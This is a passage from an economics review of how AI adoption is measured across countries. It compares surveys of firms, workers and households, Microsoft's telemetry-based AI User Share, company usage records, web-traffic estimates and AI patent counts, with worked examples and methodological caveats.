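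The ECB survey asked in June 2025 whether firms had invested in AI, defined broadly to include process automation, and in December about AI use, so it is not yet a panel on use. Yotzov and colleagues' surveys also provide only one comparable reading per country, or two for the UK, but the researchers plan to repeat the questions twice a year from 2026.

Executives are also unreliable sources on AI use at other firms. Ferrando and colleagues report that about 80% of firms underestimated how many of their competitors had invested in AI, by 18 percentage points on average. Asking managers how common AI is in their industry would therefore give much lower rates than asking about their own company.

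### The seven-country worker survey

Surveys of workers do not depend on what a respondent knows about the rest of the firm. The most detailed one covering both the US and Europe is by Bick and colleagues, who interviewed workers in the US, Germany, the UK, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. They collected about 5,000 responses per country in May and June 2025 and about 3,000 per country in January and February 2026.

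Respondents read a definition of generative AI that names ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, then answer the question "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" Those who say yes also report how many days they used it in the previous week and for how long. The wording copies an old US government question about computers at work, which makes it short and easy to answer. The question does not cover AI that generates nothing, such as fraud detection, or AI that people use without noticing.

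Respondents come from a commercial online panel and receive a small payment, so they are not a random sample of workers. Bick and colleagues set quotas for sex, age, education, income and region, and weighted the answers to match each country's labour force statistics. They also removed people who finished in under two minutes and another 3–8% whose answers looked suspicious. The sample's industry shares, which they did not target, have an average correlation of 0.79 with the official shares. Workers who are comfortable with online surveys may still use AI more than others with the same age, education and job, and weighting on those traits cannot correct for that.

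In early 2026, 43% of US workers used generative AI for their job, compared with an average of 32% in the six European countries. The UK had the highest European rate (36%) and Italy the lowest (26%).

Countries differ more in the share of working time spent using AI. US workers spent 5.2% of all their working hours using it, roughly double the share in the UK, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than triple the share in Germany, France and Italy. Americans are more likely to use AI and use it more intensively when they do. The hours are approximate because respondents chose from ranges such as "1–4 hours" a day, each of which the researchers replaced with a single value.

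Another survey gives some support for the US figure of 5.2%, which is about two hours of a 38-hour week. US employees in Yotzov and colleagues' study reported an average of 1.8 hours, with non-users counted as zero. The UK figures agree less well, since a survey of about 2,000 employees in December 2025 found about two hours a week, twice what the seven-country survey implies. Intensity of use is harder to measure than the adoption rate, so a panel built on hours would be noisier.

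Between the two rounds, the adoption rate rose by 3.6 points in the US and by 0.1 to 1.1 points in Germany, France and Italy. With 3,000 to 5,000 respondents per round, chance alone can move a country's rate by about two points. The US rise is therefore probably real, but the other three are too small to distinguish from no change.

The 2025 survey opened by asking people whether they had heard of generative AI. In an experiment on US workers, fewer people reported using AI when that question came first, possibly because some guessed that answering "no" would spare them further questions. Bick and colleagues repeated the experiment in the 2026 round and used the result to raise the 2025 rates, so each country's measured growth depends on how well that correction fits the 2025 round.

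Workers also estimated how many extra hours they would have needed in the previous week without AI. Across all workers, including non-users, their answers imply a saving of 2.3% of hours in the US and 1.4% in the six European countries. Executives reported productivity gains of about 0.3%. Both estimates could be right, because an employee who finishes a report an hour early does not necessarily produce anything more that the firm can sell. But workers cannot observe the week they would have had without AI, so they may misjudge the time saved.

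### What explains the gap between the US and Europe

To find out why fewer Europeans use AI at work, Bick and colleagues split each country's gap with the US into two parts. The method, an Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, starts from a regression of AI use on workers' characteristics, which they estimate separately for each country. If *X* stands for the average characteristics of a country's workers and *β* for how strongly each characteristic goes with AI use, the gap is

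$$A_c - A_{US} = (X_c - X_{US})\,\beta_{US} + X_c\,(\beta_c - \beta_{US})$$

The first term, the part due to composition, is how much lower US adoption would be if the US had country *c*'s mix of workers and firms but each type of worker used AI at its actual US rate. For example, university graduates are about 25 percentage points more likely to use AI than other workers, so a country whose graduate share is 10 points below the American one would have an adoption rate about 2.5 points lower for that reason alone. The remaining term covers differences in adoption between similar workers in the two countries.

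The average gap with the United States is 10.9 percentage points, and differences in the mix of workers and firms account for 6.1 of them, or 55%. Two thirds of that comes from occupation, industry and firm size, and one third from age, education and sex. These differences explain the whole gap in Sweden but none of it in the UK, where the mix of workers and firms would predict an adoption rate at least as high as the American one.

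When the regression also includes whether the employer encourages workers to use AI, composition and encouragement together account for more than 95% of the gap in five of the six countries and 67% in the UK. Encouragement alone accounts for 80% of the average gap. Among workers who received neither AI tools nor training, 47% used AI if their employer encouraged it, compared with 10% if not.

The decomposition is a way of accounting for differences and does not show that encouragement would close the gap. Employers may encourage AI because their staff already use it, and people who use AI are more likely to notice a message that promotes it. Workers also report encouragement and their own AI use in the same questionnaire, so an optimistic respondent may overstate both.

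### Household surveys

Eurostat's yearly survey of ICT use by households covers many more countries, because every EU member and several neighbours take part. In 2025 national statistical offices interviewed about 330,000 people aged 16 to 74 in the EU, face to face, by telephone or online, according to Our World in Data's *Share of people in European countries using generative AI tools* (2026). The 2025 round was the first with questions on generative AI.

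Respondents read or hear a definition and then report whether, in the last three months, they have used any generative AI tool "to create content like text, images, programming code, or videos". Those who have then tick private, professional or educational purposes. People who tried a chatbot once in that period count as users, but some who only ask chatbots questions may answer no because the question refers to creating content.

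Eurostat (2026) reports that a third of people had used generative AI. Denmark had the highest rate at 48%, followed by Estonia and Malta at 47%. Age makes a larger difference than nationality. Among 16-to-24-year-olds, 64% had used it, compared with 7% of those aged 65 to 74. Two countries with identical rates within each age group would therefore have different overall rates if one had an older population.

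Only 46% of these users had used AI for work, or about 15% of everyone aged 16 to 74. That is far below the 32% in the European worker survey, partly because the household figure's denominator includes pensioners, students and the unemployed.

Across the OECD, 36.8% of individuals used generative AI in 2025, according to ITIF, a US technology think tank that cites the organisation's database. The share was above 75% among students aged 16 and over and 14% among people aged 55 to 75. The OECD figure for people in employment, 41.1%, includes those who use generative AI only outside work. The rate among the unemployed is 36.7%, according to CX Network's *Generative AI used by more than one third of people across OECD*, which means much of this use has nothing to do with jobs. For a study of productivity, the rate for professional purposes is a better measure than the household rate, which is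 at best a proxy.

Eurostat publishes the household results by age, education and employment status but not by industry, so researchers can use them to build a panel of countries once more years are available, but not a panel of industries within countries.

Survey questions differ more outside Europe. In 2025, an expert group at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, compared them and advised statistical offices on how to ask about AI. The table draws on the group's list.

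| Survey | Period covered | What respondents report |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, national module (2025) | Ever | Use of AI tools to generate text, images or other content |
| Brazil (2025) | Last 3 months | Use of AI tools such as ChatGPT or WhatsApp's Meta AI |
| Colombia | Last 12 months | Use of AI tools, as one of several internet activities |
| UK (2023) | Past month | How far people chose to use AI in daily life, and use of chatbots |
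| UN Development Programme (2025) | Past 12 months | How often people used tools such as ChatGPT |

ITU's *Report of the EGH subgroup on measuring artificial intelligence* (2025) mainly advises asking only about AI use that people are aware of. The group also found that a question such as "Have you used AI?" often fails because people interpret it differently, and it recommends asking about concrete activities or areas of life instead. Activities such as generating an image are easier to recognise, but the list needs frequent updates, and each update can break the time series, as adding an eighth technology did in the EU enterprise survey. Areas such as work or education stay the same for longer, but people may not connect a tool with them unless they see examples.

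Asking only about conscious use makes answers more reliable, but it leaves out unrecognised use that an economist might want to count. A translation feature in an email program can save time whether or not its user knows that it is AI. The undercount is probably uneven, since people who know more about the technology are better at recognising it. Measured use may therefore be higher in well-educated countries partly because people there recognise AI more often.

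### How far worker and firm measures agree

Several researchers have checked whether countries with high rates of reported AI use among workers also have high rates among firms. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rates rise together in a straight line, even if one is always several times the other.

| Worker data | Firm data (EU enterprise survey) | Units compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
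| Seven-country worker survey | 2025 | 5 EU countries | 0.99 |
| EU household survey, use for work | 2025 | 33 countries | 0.73 |
| Seven-country worker survey | 2025 | Industries within countries | 0.75 |
| European Working Conditions Survey | 2024 | 31 countries | 0.87 |
| European Working Conditions Survey | 2024 | 303 country-industry cells | 0.86 |

The first three figures come from Bick and colleagues. The 0.99 correlation is the least informative because it is based on only five countries, so the true correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.85. Worker and firm adoption rates have a correlation of 0.73, which means they share only about half of their variation across countries.

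*From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) is the source of the last two and uses the European Working Conditions Survey. The survey's interviewers spoke face to face with about 36,600 workers in 35 countries, mostly in the first half of 2024. They asked whether people used "artificial intelligence that simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations" at work, with ChatGPT among the examples. Overall, 12% said they did, with national shares ranging from under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg. The survey draws a random sample, so it avoids the main weakness of online panels.

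Similar AI adoption rates among workers and firms can be misleading. When Henseke limited the sample to EU employees in organisations like those in the enterprise survey, 13.8% of workers used AI, close to the 13.5% of firms that did so in 2024. But the firm rate is not weighted by employment, so far more than 13.5% of workers must have worked for firms that used AI, and most of them did not use it themselves.

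The correlations also do not show whether the measures agree on the variation that a panel regression uses. In almost every country, information technology firms and their staff use AI more than hotels and their staff do, and this alone produces a high correlation across industries. Constants for each country and industry remove these differences. Neither study reports the correlation that remains, which is probably lower. Sampling error adds to the problem. Henseke's data contain on average about 100 workers per industry in each country, so an adoption rate of 12% has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way.

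### Slovenia, Italy and informal use

Some countries clearly depart from the general pattern. In 2024 Slovenia's firms reported about as much AI use as firms in Germany and Austria, but its workers reported only about half as much as theirs. Worker use is also lower than firm rates would predict in Italy, Portugal, Serbia, and Bosnia and Herzegovina. Henseke suggests that some of the AI in such countries runs in the background, where employees do not see it.

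The worker data for Italy may be inaccurate. The EU household survey and the seven-country worker survey differ by 12.5 points for Italian workers, compared with 9.9 points for Germany and about three for France, Sweden and the Netherlands. Other Italian surveys also suggest that the household figure is too low. The household survey found that 19.9% of people had used generative AI within three months in 2025, while the Italian Survey of Consumer Expectations had found that 20.1% used it within a single month a year earlier. A longer window and another year of growth should have produced a higher rate. Ranking countries by the household survey would therefore probably place Italy too low.

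Employees who use AI on their own initiative create the opposite gap, with workers reporting more use than firms do. Henseke finds a large gap of this kind in a smaller number of country-industry cells.

The worker survey gives a rough estimate of how common such use is. In early 2026, 44% of US employees had no encouragement, tools or training from their employer, compared with 70% in Italy. If about 10% of these workers used AI in each country, as in the pooled sample, those users made up about a tenth of all AI users at work in the US and more than a quarter in Italy. Firm surveys would then miss a larger share of worker use in low-adoption countries and exaggerate the gap between them and high-adoption countries.

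Informal use also distorts growth rates. If 30 of a firm's 100 employees use a chatbot on private accounts and the firm then buys licences for them, an enterprise survey may record a new adopter while a worker survey records no change. If employers bought licences sooner in some countries than in others, a panel of firm adoption rates would show faster adoption there, even if employees' use of AI had barely changed.

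## Usage records from AI companies and web traffic

AI companies' records include chatbot use that employers may not notice, such as staff using private accounts. Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have used such records to produce country figures, and economists have produced similar figures from estimates of traffic to chatbot websites. These sources do not depend on respondents' memory or how they read a question, and they cover many countries that have no official survey of AI use. But each covers only some products, and using a company's records to estimate what share of a population uses AI requires several assumptions.

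### How Microsoft estimates AI use in 147 economies

*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how Microsoft calculates its AI User Share, an estimate of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI. The calculation starts with telemetry, the usage data that Windows computers send to Microsoft unless their users opt out. This data shows who visited any of 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Microsoft's Copilot.

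Microsoft first drops everyone with less than 90 minutes of recorded activity in a month. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that this threshold applies to all computer activity, not just time spent on AI. It is meant to keep people who rarely use their PC from lowering the rate. For example, if 30 of 100 recorded users visit an AI site and 20 others fall below the threshold, the rate is 30% without the threshold and 37.5% (30 of 80) with it.

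Many users refuse to share their data, especially in parts of Europe. Where the opt-in rate is below the global average, Microsoft blends the country's own figure with the global one. If γ is the share of the country's recorded users who use AI, γ̄ the global average of that share, α the country's opt-in rate and ᾱ the global average opt-in rate, the blended share is

$$\hat{\gamma} = \begin{cases} \gamma & \text{if } \alpha > \bar{\alpha} \\ \bar{\gamma}\,\dfrac{\bar{\alpha}-\alpha}{\bar{\alpha}} + \gamma\,\dfrac{\alpha}{\bar{\alpha}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

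In a country with a tenth of the average opt-in rate, the global average gets a weight of 90% and the country's own data 10%.

The blended share describes people who use a PC. To extend it to everyone of working age, Microsoft estimates how many PCs and tablets there are per person, *d*, by dividing its count of active Windows devices by Windows' market share. It then rescales that ratio:

$$s = 0.9 \times \frac{d - d_{\min}}{d_{90} - d_{\min}} + 0.1$$

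Here *d*<sub>min</sub> is the lowest ratio of any country and *d*<sub>90</sub> is the ratio at the 90th percentile. The country with the lowest ratio gets a factor of 0.1, and one at the 90th percentile gets 1, as if everyone there had a computer. The factor measures a country's position relative to others, so it can fall when other countries buy more devices. The method also assumes that people with Macs use AI as often as Windows users.

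To account for phones, Microsoft multiplies the desktop share by the country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic, which it takes from the analytics company StatCounter. If that ratio is more than 1.8 times the regional average, Microsoft uses the regional average instead. Multiplying by this ratio assumes that people divide their AI use between phone and computer as they do the rest of their browsing.

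Some people use AI on both computers and phones. To avoid counting them twice, Microsoft estimates their share by multiplying the desktop share by the mobile share, and subtracts the result from the sum of the two. This would be correct if people who use AI on a computer were no more likely than others to use it on a phone. Misra and colleagues concede that they probably are more likely, so the final figure is likely to be somewhat too high.

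### One country worked through

In a hypothetical country, 40% of recorded users visit AI sites, compared with a global average of 15%, and the opt-in rate is half the global rate. Blending the two shares gives 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 40% = 27.5%. With a device factor of 0.8, the desktop share is 22%. If mobile traffic equals desktop traffic, the mobile share is also 22%, and the estimated overlap is 0.22 × 0.22, or 4.8%. The AI User Share is then 22% + 22% − 4.8%, or about 39%.

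This is close to the 40% at the start, but only by coincidence. The table changes one input at a time and does not change the recorded 40%.

| Change to the example | AI User Share |
|---|---|
| None | 39.2% |
| No blending | 53.8% |
| Device factor of 0.6 instead of 0.8 | 30.3% |
| Mobile traffic half of desktop traffic | 30.6% |
| Mobile traffic 1.5 times desktop traffic | 47.7% |
| Half of desktop AI users also use AI on a phone | 33.0% |
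| Every desktop AI user also uses AI on a phone | 22.0% |
| Opt-in rate three quarters of the global rate | 46.7% |
| Global average of 17% instead of 15% | 40.4% |

The same recorded behaviour is compatible with any adoption rate from 22% to 54%. The last two rows matter most for a panel. If more people in the country agree to share their data, its measured adoption rises by more than seven percentage points even though nobody has started using AI. The country's figure also rises if use grows elsewhere in the world.

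Microsoft can make individual estimates for only 111 of the 147 economies. The others have too little traffic or fewer than 2 million people, so Microsoft assigns them the average of a group of neighbours. Nigeria, Ghana and Niger therefore all have a share of 8.71%, and a regression that includes all three counts one estimate three times. Telemetry is also sparse in Russia, Iran and parts of China, and the list of services omits Doubao, the chatbot of the Chinese company ByteDance.

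Our World in Data notes in *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) that the measure also leaves out AI features inside productivity tools and enterprise systems. People using the SAP assistant that KPMG bought, for instance, would not be counted unless they also visited a chatbot.

### Microsoft's releases since 2025

Microsoft's figures on AI adoption among working-age people cover each half of 2025 and then single quarters. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) put the world average at 17.8%, up from 15.1% in the first half of 2025. The newest release, from 21 September 2026, puts the average for the second quarter at 18.8%, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The US ranked 21st at 33.0%. The average was 28.8% for the Global North and 16.2% for the Global South.

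News reports give different figures for the United Arab Emirates, the top-ranked country. IT之家 gives 70.1%, which is the first-quarter figure. The Thai news site RYT9 (2026), reporting on the same release, gives 73.3%, which is probably the correct figure for the second quarter.

Among the leading economies, AI use grew fastest in South Korea, from 25.9% to 40.6% in about a year. Microsoft attributes much of the growth in Asia to AI models' better performance in local languages, and says that ChatGPT use in South Korea surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better in Korean than its predecessors.

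### Anthropic's and OpenAI's own records

The AI developers know more about their users than Microsoft does, but each has data only on its own. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) uses both companies' published country data to test a measure of how exposed national economies are to AI.

Anthropic publishes figures on the use of Claude by country. Murugan and colleagues use those for Claude.ai, the company's chatbot, from 5 to 12 February 2026, and express them per 100,000 people of working age. The figures measure the amount of use, so a few heavy users can raise a small country's figure. A low figure may mean only that people there prefer ChatGPT or a local rival. The figures also exclude use by firms that build Claude into their own software, because they reach it through a programming interface rather than Claude.ai.

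OpenAI ranks countries by messages per capita in a sample of consumer ChatGPT conversations from all of 2025, but does not release the underlying rates. The sample excludes company subscriptions. Ranks are also awkward to use in a panel, because if use doubled in every country, no rank would change.

The two datasets contain more than one number per country, however. In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) used a language model to judge which of 18,797 work tasks current technology could feasibly automate in each of 124 economies. They compared the resulting scores with what people do on ChatGPT and Claude. After they adjusted for income, internet use and region, the scores were more closely linked to the work-related share of use than to overall use. Total chatbot use therefore includes a lot that has little to do with a country's jobs.

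### Web traffic

Economists outside these companies can buy estimates of how many people visit a website. *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, which Liu and Wang wrote for the World Bank in August 2024, uses such estimates from the analytics firm Semrush. According to Misra and colleagues, it ranks countries by ChatGPT traffic per internet user, with Brunei, Suriname, and St Kitts and Nevis at the top.

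Misra and colleagues suspect that a small number of heavy users, or the difficulty of measuring traffic in tiny populations, produced that order. For example, if 50 of a country's 1,000 internet users each visit ChatGPT 40 times a month, the country averages two visits per internet user. A country where 400 out of 1,000 each visit four times a month averages 1.6, though it has eight times as many ChatGPT users.

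Dividing by internet users also changes which countries look advanced. In Microsoft's data, Zambia's share rises from 12% of working-age people to 34% of those with internet access, and Pakistan's from 10% to 33%. Misra and colleagues conclude that a lack of access, rather than a lack of interest, holds back AI use in such places. The conversion fails for economies without their own estimate. Burundi's figure of 6.4% is a regional average, not a measurement of AI use there, and dividing it by the country's very low internet access gives 55%, more than Norway or France.

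The OECD.AI team's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* estimates monthly use in 37 countries from February 2024 to March 2026. The data come from Similarweb, which combines a panel of internet users with information from websites and other sources. Each estimate is the number of people who visited ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, counted once even if they visited more than one, divided by the whole population. Average use rose from about 18% in January 2025 to 28% in January 2026. Singapore had the highest rate, at 63%, almost exactly Microsoft's figure for the first quarter of 2026.

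The estimates omit mobile apps, AI inside other software and use through programming interfaces. They are also monthly averages, so someone who visits a chatbot once in three months counts for less than in Eurostat's household survey, where a single use in that time is enough to be counted as a user. For the last quarter of 2025 the OECD.AI rate was 27%, compared with just under 33% in Eurostat's survey and 30% in Microsoft's data, although the three averages cover different countries and age groups.

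Across countries, the OECD.AI rates have a correlation of 0.78 with Microsoft's and 0.63 with those from Eurostat's household survey, so the OECD.AI and Eurostat rates share only about 40% of their variation. The closer match with Microsoft may reflect a common weakness, since both sources count visits to chatbot websites and use modelling to cover people they cannot observe.

The sources agree less on growth rates than on levels. In the OECD.AI data, use more than doubled in Japan and Turkey in 2025. Microsoft's data show increases of 34% in Japan and 30% in Turkey between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Some of the gap comes from Microsoft's later starting point, but the disagreement still matters because panel regressions rely on these changes.

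The table sets out what each source counts.

| Source | What it counts | Population | Main omissions | Data period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's AI User Share | Visitors to listed AI services | Ages 15–64, 147 economies | AI inside other software; thin data in Russia, Iran and parts of China | First half of 2025 to second quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic | Use of Claude.ai | Working-age people | All rivals; programming interface | One week in February 2026 |
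| OpenAI | Consumer ChatGPT messages, as ranks | Whole country, per head | All rivals; business use | 2025 |
| Liu and Wang | ChatGPT site traffic | Internet users | People offline | Published August 2024 |
| OECD.AI | Visitors to three chatbot sites | Whole population, 37 countries | Apps; programming interfaces; AI inside other software | February 2024 to March 2026 |

### Denmark, Poland and Bulgaria

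Microsoft's figures and the EU enterprise survey order European countries very differently.

| Country | Firms using AI, EU enterprise survey 2025 | Microsoft's AI User Share, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 42.0% | 26.6% |
| Germany | 26% | 26.5% |
| Ireland | 20% | 41.7% |
| Bulgaria | 8.6% | 25.4% |
| Poland | 8.4% | 26.4% |
| Romania | 5.2% | 15.3% |

Danish firms are five times as likely to use AI as Polish firms, yet Microsoft's estimates of the share of people using AI differ by less than a percentage point between the two countries. Some disagreement is expected because one measure counts firms and the other counts people. A few large employers could bring AI to many workers while barely raising the share of firms that use it.

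Private use is a second reason, and it may be the main one for Poland and Bulgaria. In Eurostat's household survey, fewer than half of generative AI users had used it for work. Students, unemployed people and employees who use a chatbot on their own phones raise Microsoft's figure but not the share of firms using AI. So a quarter of Bulgarians could well use AI even though fewer than a tenth of Bulgarian firms do.

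Neither reason explains Denmark's result. The household survey, which also counts people and includes private use, found that 48% of Danes had used generative AI, the highest rate in the EU. Microsoft's figure for the second half of 2025 was 28.7%. It leaves out people over 64, who use AI least, so it should be higher than the survey's. Misra and colleagues noticed that Denmark's figure is lower than its income would predict, and suggested public attitudes, education, workplace integration or regulation as reasons. The survey results make measurement error a more likely explanation.

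Blending is the obvious possible explanation, and the later releases make it more plausible. Microsoft's top 25 included 15 European countries in both the second half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026.

| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Proportional rise, last two periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 26.6% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 8.7% |
| Germany | 26.5% | 28.6% | 31.1% | 8.7% |
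| Poland | 26.4% | 28.5% | 31.0% | 8.8% |
| France | 40.9% | 44.0% | 47.8% | 8.6% |
| Norway | 45.3% | 46.4% | 48.6% | 4.7% |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 37.1% | 20.8% |
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 9.2% |

The figures for 13 of the 15 European countries, all except Norway and Spain, grew by between 8.0% and 8.8%. Growth in the ten other economies on the list ranged from 4% to 21%. It would be strange if people in Denmark, Poland, Italy and Ireland had taken up AI at practically the same pace, when Danish and Polish firms differ so much. Blending would produce this pattern if most of these countries had low opt-in rates, since their figures would then largely follow the world average. Only each country's opt-in rate could settle this. If the explanation is right, blending would affect the estimated slope and also leave a regression on these 13 countries with almost no real differences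 in growth to work with.

### How exposure relates to the company measures

Murugan and colleagues offer another check on the company data. They define a country's AI exposure as the average exposure of its occupations, weighted by how many people work in each. The occupation scores come from the International Labour Organization and are based on workers' and experts' judgements of how far AI could automate individual tasks. National exposure ranges from 0.14 in Burundi, where most people farm, to 0.37 in Luxembourg, which has a large financial sector.

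They then compared exposure with each company's data separately. The samples differ because each company covers different countries.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 114 | 88 | 106 |
| Difference that goes with 0.10 more exposure | 12 times as much Claude use per person | Rank higher by about half the list | About 20 points more adoption |
| Variation explained by exposure alone | 77% | 81% | 61% |
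| Explained by white-collar share and income | 86.3% | 90.8% | 67.0% |
| Explained when exposure is added to those two | 86.3% | 90.9% | 67.1% |

Exposure predicts all three measures well, but the last two rows show that it adds almost nothing once white-collar employment and national income are known. Countries with many office workers and high incomes use more AI, and the exposure index mostly reflects those two factors. The result gives the company measures limited support, since three sets of records from competing firms all rise with income and office work, as one would expect of real adoption.

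The fit between usage records and countries' income and job mix is little help in judging whether the records can support a panel study, because income and job mix hardly change from one year to the next and country constants would absorb them. Income and job mix explain Microsoft's data least well, leaving a third of the variation unexplained. Real differences in national habits could be responsible, and so could the device, mobile and blending steps in Microsoft's method.

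Denmark's exposure score is 0.324 and Poland's is 0.317, so the fitted line predicts a gap of only about 1.4 points between them. Their job mix gives little reason to expect Danes to use AI far more than Poles, which leaves incomes, employers and habits to explain why Danish firms and households report so much use.

### What these series allow in a panel

Microsoft has published four readings, the first starting in late 2024 and the last ending in June 2026. Yearly productivity statistics provide one or two observations per country over that period. Quarterly data on output and hours would provide more, but only for the mostly rich countries that publish them promptly. Microsoft does not break its figures down by industry, so researchers cannot remove national shocks by comparing industries within a country.

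The definition has also changed, with the first two readings covering half-years and the next two covering quarters. Someone who tries a chatbot once is more likely to be counted over a longer period, so the change may have reduced measured growth at the start of 2026. Microsoft says it is still refining the measure. The growth rates it reported in May 2026 for South Korea and Japan match the values in the original paper, so it had not revised its first figures for those countries by then. Updated estimates of device numbers, mobile traffic or opt-in rates would still shift a country's share between releases, so researchers should save a copy of each.

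Usage records show changes in adoption sooner than any survey. When the Chinese company DeepSeek launched its assistant in January 2025, Microsoft's three-month average for China rose from 8% to 20%, while the US stayed at about 25%. The enterprise survey could not have shown such a jump until a year later. The country table in the same paper gives China 15.4%, probably because it pools months from before and after the launch, so a researcher who used the table would miss most of the jump.

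Launches like these could help identify the effect of adoption on productivity. Better Korean or Japanese in a new model raises adoption in one country for reasons unrelated to how its economy was doing, which is what an instrument needs. But better Korean also makes existing users more productive, so it could raise productivity without raising the adoption rate. An economist who used language quality as an instrument would attribute existing users' gains to new users and overstate the effect of adoption.

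The company records are most useful for comparisons within countries. Garg and colleagues used Claude data for 95 countries, with a constant for each country and for each activity in each month. These constants remove a country's overall preference for Claude and any worldwide surge in an activity such as coding. They found that an activity takes up a larger share of Claude use where their scores rate it as easier to automate. The association is about 0.2 standard deviations for broad activities but only 0.02 for single tasks. The outcome is still use of one chatbot, and no statistical office publishes productivity by work activity to compare with it.

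## Patents, job adverts and readiness indices

The EU enterprise survey and the usage records cover only a few recent years. Economists who study growth over decades need an indicator that goes back further, and many use patents. A patent gives its owner the exclusive right to an invention for a limited time, and in return the patent office publishes a description of it. Offices keep these descriptions with dates and the names of inventors and owners, so a researcher today can count the AI patents from 1975.

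Gonzales (2023), in *Implications of AI innovation on economic growth*, built such a count for a panel of 165 countries from 1970 to 2019. Gonzales also considered the index of countries' AI readiness that the consultancy Oxford Insights has published since 2017, but it covered too few years.

### How researchers count AI patents

Patent offices in the US and China have no official category for AI, so researchers must find the AI patents themselves. The simplest way is to search for keywords. Gonzales searched Google's public patent database for phrases such as "machine learning", "face recognition" and "virtual assistant", and used only fairly specific terms because other fields share some of AI's jargon. A longer list would find more AI patents, but also more unrelated ones.

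Other researchers identify AI patents by the classification codes that show each patent's technical field. *Artificial Intelligence and Skills* (2026), a study of listed Chinese firms, uses codes for areas such as neural networks and computer vision. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents, combines codes with key phrases. *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research* (2023) applied WIPO's codes and key phrases to US patents and found 132,000 AI patents granted between 1976 and 2019.

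Researchers can also train a text classifier. Staff at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) sorted a sample of patents by hand into AI and non-AI, trained a neural network on the sample and used it to classify the rest. In *AI Patents in the United States and China*, Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a newer language model on the same sample. It flagged 876,668 of the 7.7 million patents that the USPTO granted between 1976 and 2023. That is over six times the keyword-and-code count, which covers only four fewer years.

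Fang and colleagues judge both classifiers by precision, the share of flagged patents that concern AI, and recall, the share of AI patents that the classifier flags. Their model reaches 97.0% precision and 91.3% recall on US patents, compared with 40.5% and 37.5% for the USPTO's. They checked its results on Chinese patents indirectly and found that the flagged patents have strong citation links to US AI patents and use similar vocabulary.

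A classifier that mislabels many patents can still give a nearly correct total. Suppose the USPTO's model flags 1,000 patents and its test results hold for patents in general. Then 405 of the flagged patents concern AI, and since these are 37.5% of all real AI patents, the true total is 1,080. The count is only 7% too low, although about six in ten of the flagged patents do not concern AI. In a panel, however, false positives and missed patents would have to cancel to the same degree in every country and year, which is unlikely when countries specialise in different technologies.

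Next, the researcher chooses which documents to count. Counting only granted patents excludes ideas that examiners rejected, but an office may grant a patent several years after the inventor applies. *Artificial Intelligence and Skills* therefore counts applications, which are more current. Inventors often file the same invention in several countries. To avoid counting it more than once, Our World in Data's *Annual patent applications related to AI per million people* (2026) counts patent families, each of which contains all the documents that describe one invention.

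Researchers also have to assign each patent to a country. If an engineer in Warsaw works for a Californian company that files first in the US, the patent is Polish by inventor but American by owner and filing office. Choosing between inventor and owner makes little difference for rich countries. Parteka and Kordalska (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and productivity*, report that AI made up 1.80% of all patents in OECD countries in 2016 when patents were assigned by owner and 1.78% when assigned by inventor. Outside the OECD, the shares were further apart in 2000, at 0.40% by owner and 0.51% by inventor.

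The filing office can matter much more. Our World in Data assigns each patent family to the place where it was first filed, as a rough sign of where inventors expect to develop, make or sell their invention. If a Danish firm files first with the European Patent Office, the family counts towards that office, not Denmark.

Large countries have more inventors, so Gonzales divides the patent count by population, and Parteka and Kordalska divide it by the number of people employed. Gonzales then takes logarithms, as economists often do when a few countries have far more patents than the rest. But zero has no logarithm, and in the early 1970s even the leading countries had few AI patents. Gonzales adds up five years at a time, which leaves fewer zeros. Dropping the remaining zeros would restrict the panel to countries that already invent AI.

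Many economists add 1 to every value before taking the logarithm, but then the result depends on the unit. If a country's patents double from 0.1 to 0.2 per million people, the logarithm of one plus the rate rises by 0.09. If the same patents are counted per billion people, the rate doubles from 100 to 200 and the logarithm rises by 0.69.

Patent counts are also out of date when they appear. Offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing, and some take years. The Our World in Data series, updated in April 2026, ends in 2021, so it overlaps with the EU enterprise survey in only one year. Counts of grants are available sooner, but a patent granted in 2024 may describe an invention from several years earlier.

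### How little the definitions overlap

*Measuring artificial intelligence* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2025) applies four definitions of an AI patent to all patents the USPTO granted between 1990 and 2019. One definition uses keywords, another uses citations to scientific work on AI, and the other two are WIPO's method and the USPTO's classifier.

Together the four methods identified about 732,000 patents, but only 10,062 of them, or 1.4%, meet all four definitions. The share is low partly because the keyword set has only 54,145 patents, which limits it to about 7%. But even within the keyword set, fewer than one patent in five meets the other three definitions. Any two of the sets have at most 20% of their combined patents in common.

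The definitions also give different growth rates, which matters more for a panel. Between 2010 and 2019, the keyword and WIPO counts grew roughly three to four times as fast as the other two. In 2019, AI made up 3% to 17% of new US patents, depending on the definition.

Japan is an example of how this affects a single country. Multiplying the size of each set by Japan's rounded share gives approximate counts of Japanese AI patents at the US patent office.

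| Definition | AI patents, all countries | Japan's share | Japanese AI patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 54,145 | 14% | 7,600 |
| Citations of AI research | 178,004 | 8% | 14,200 |
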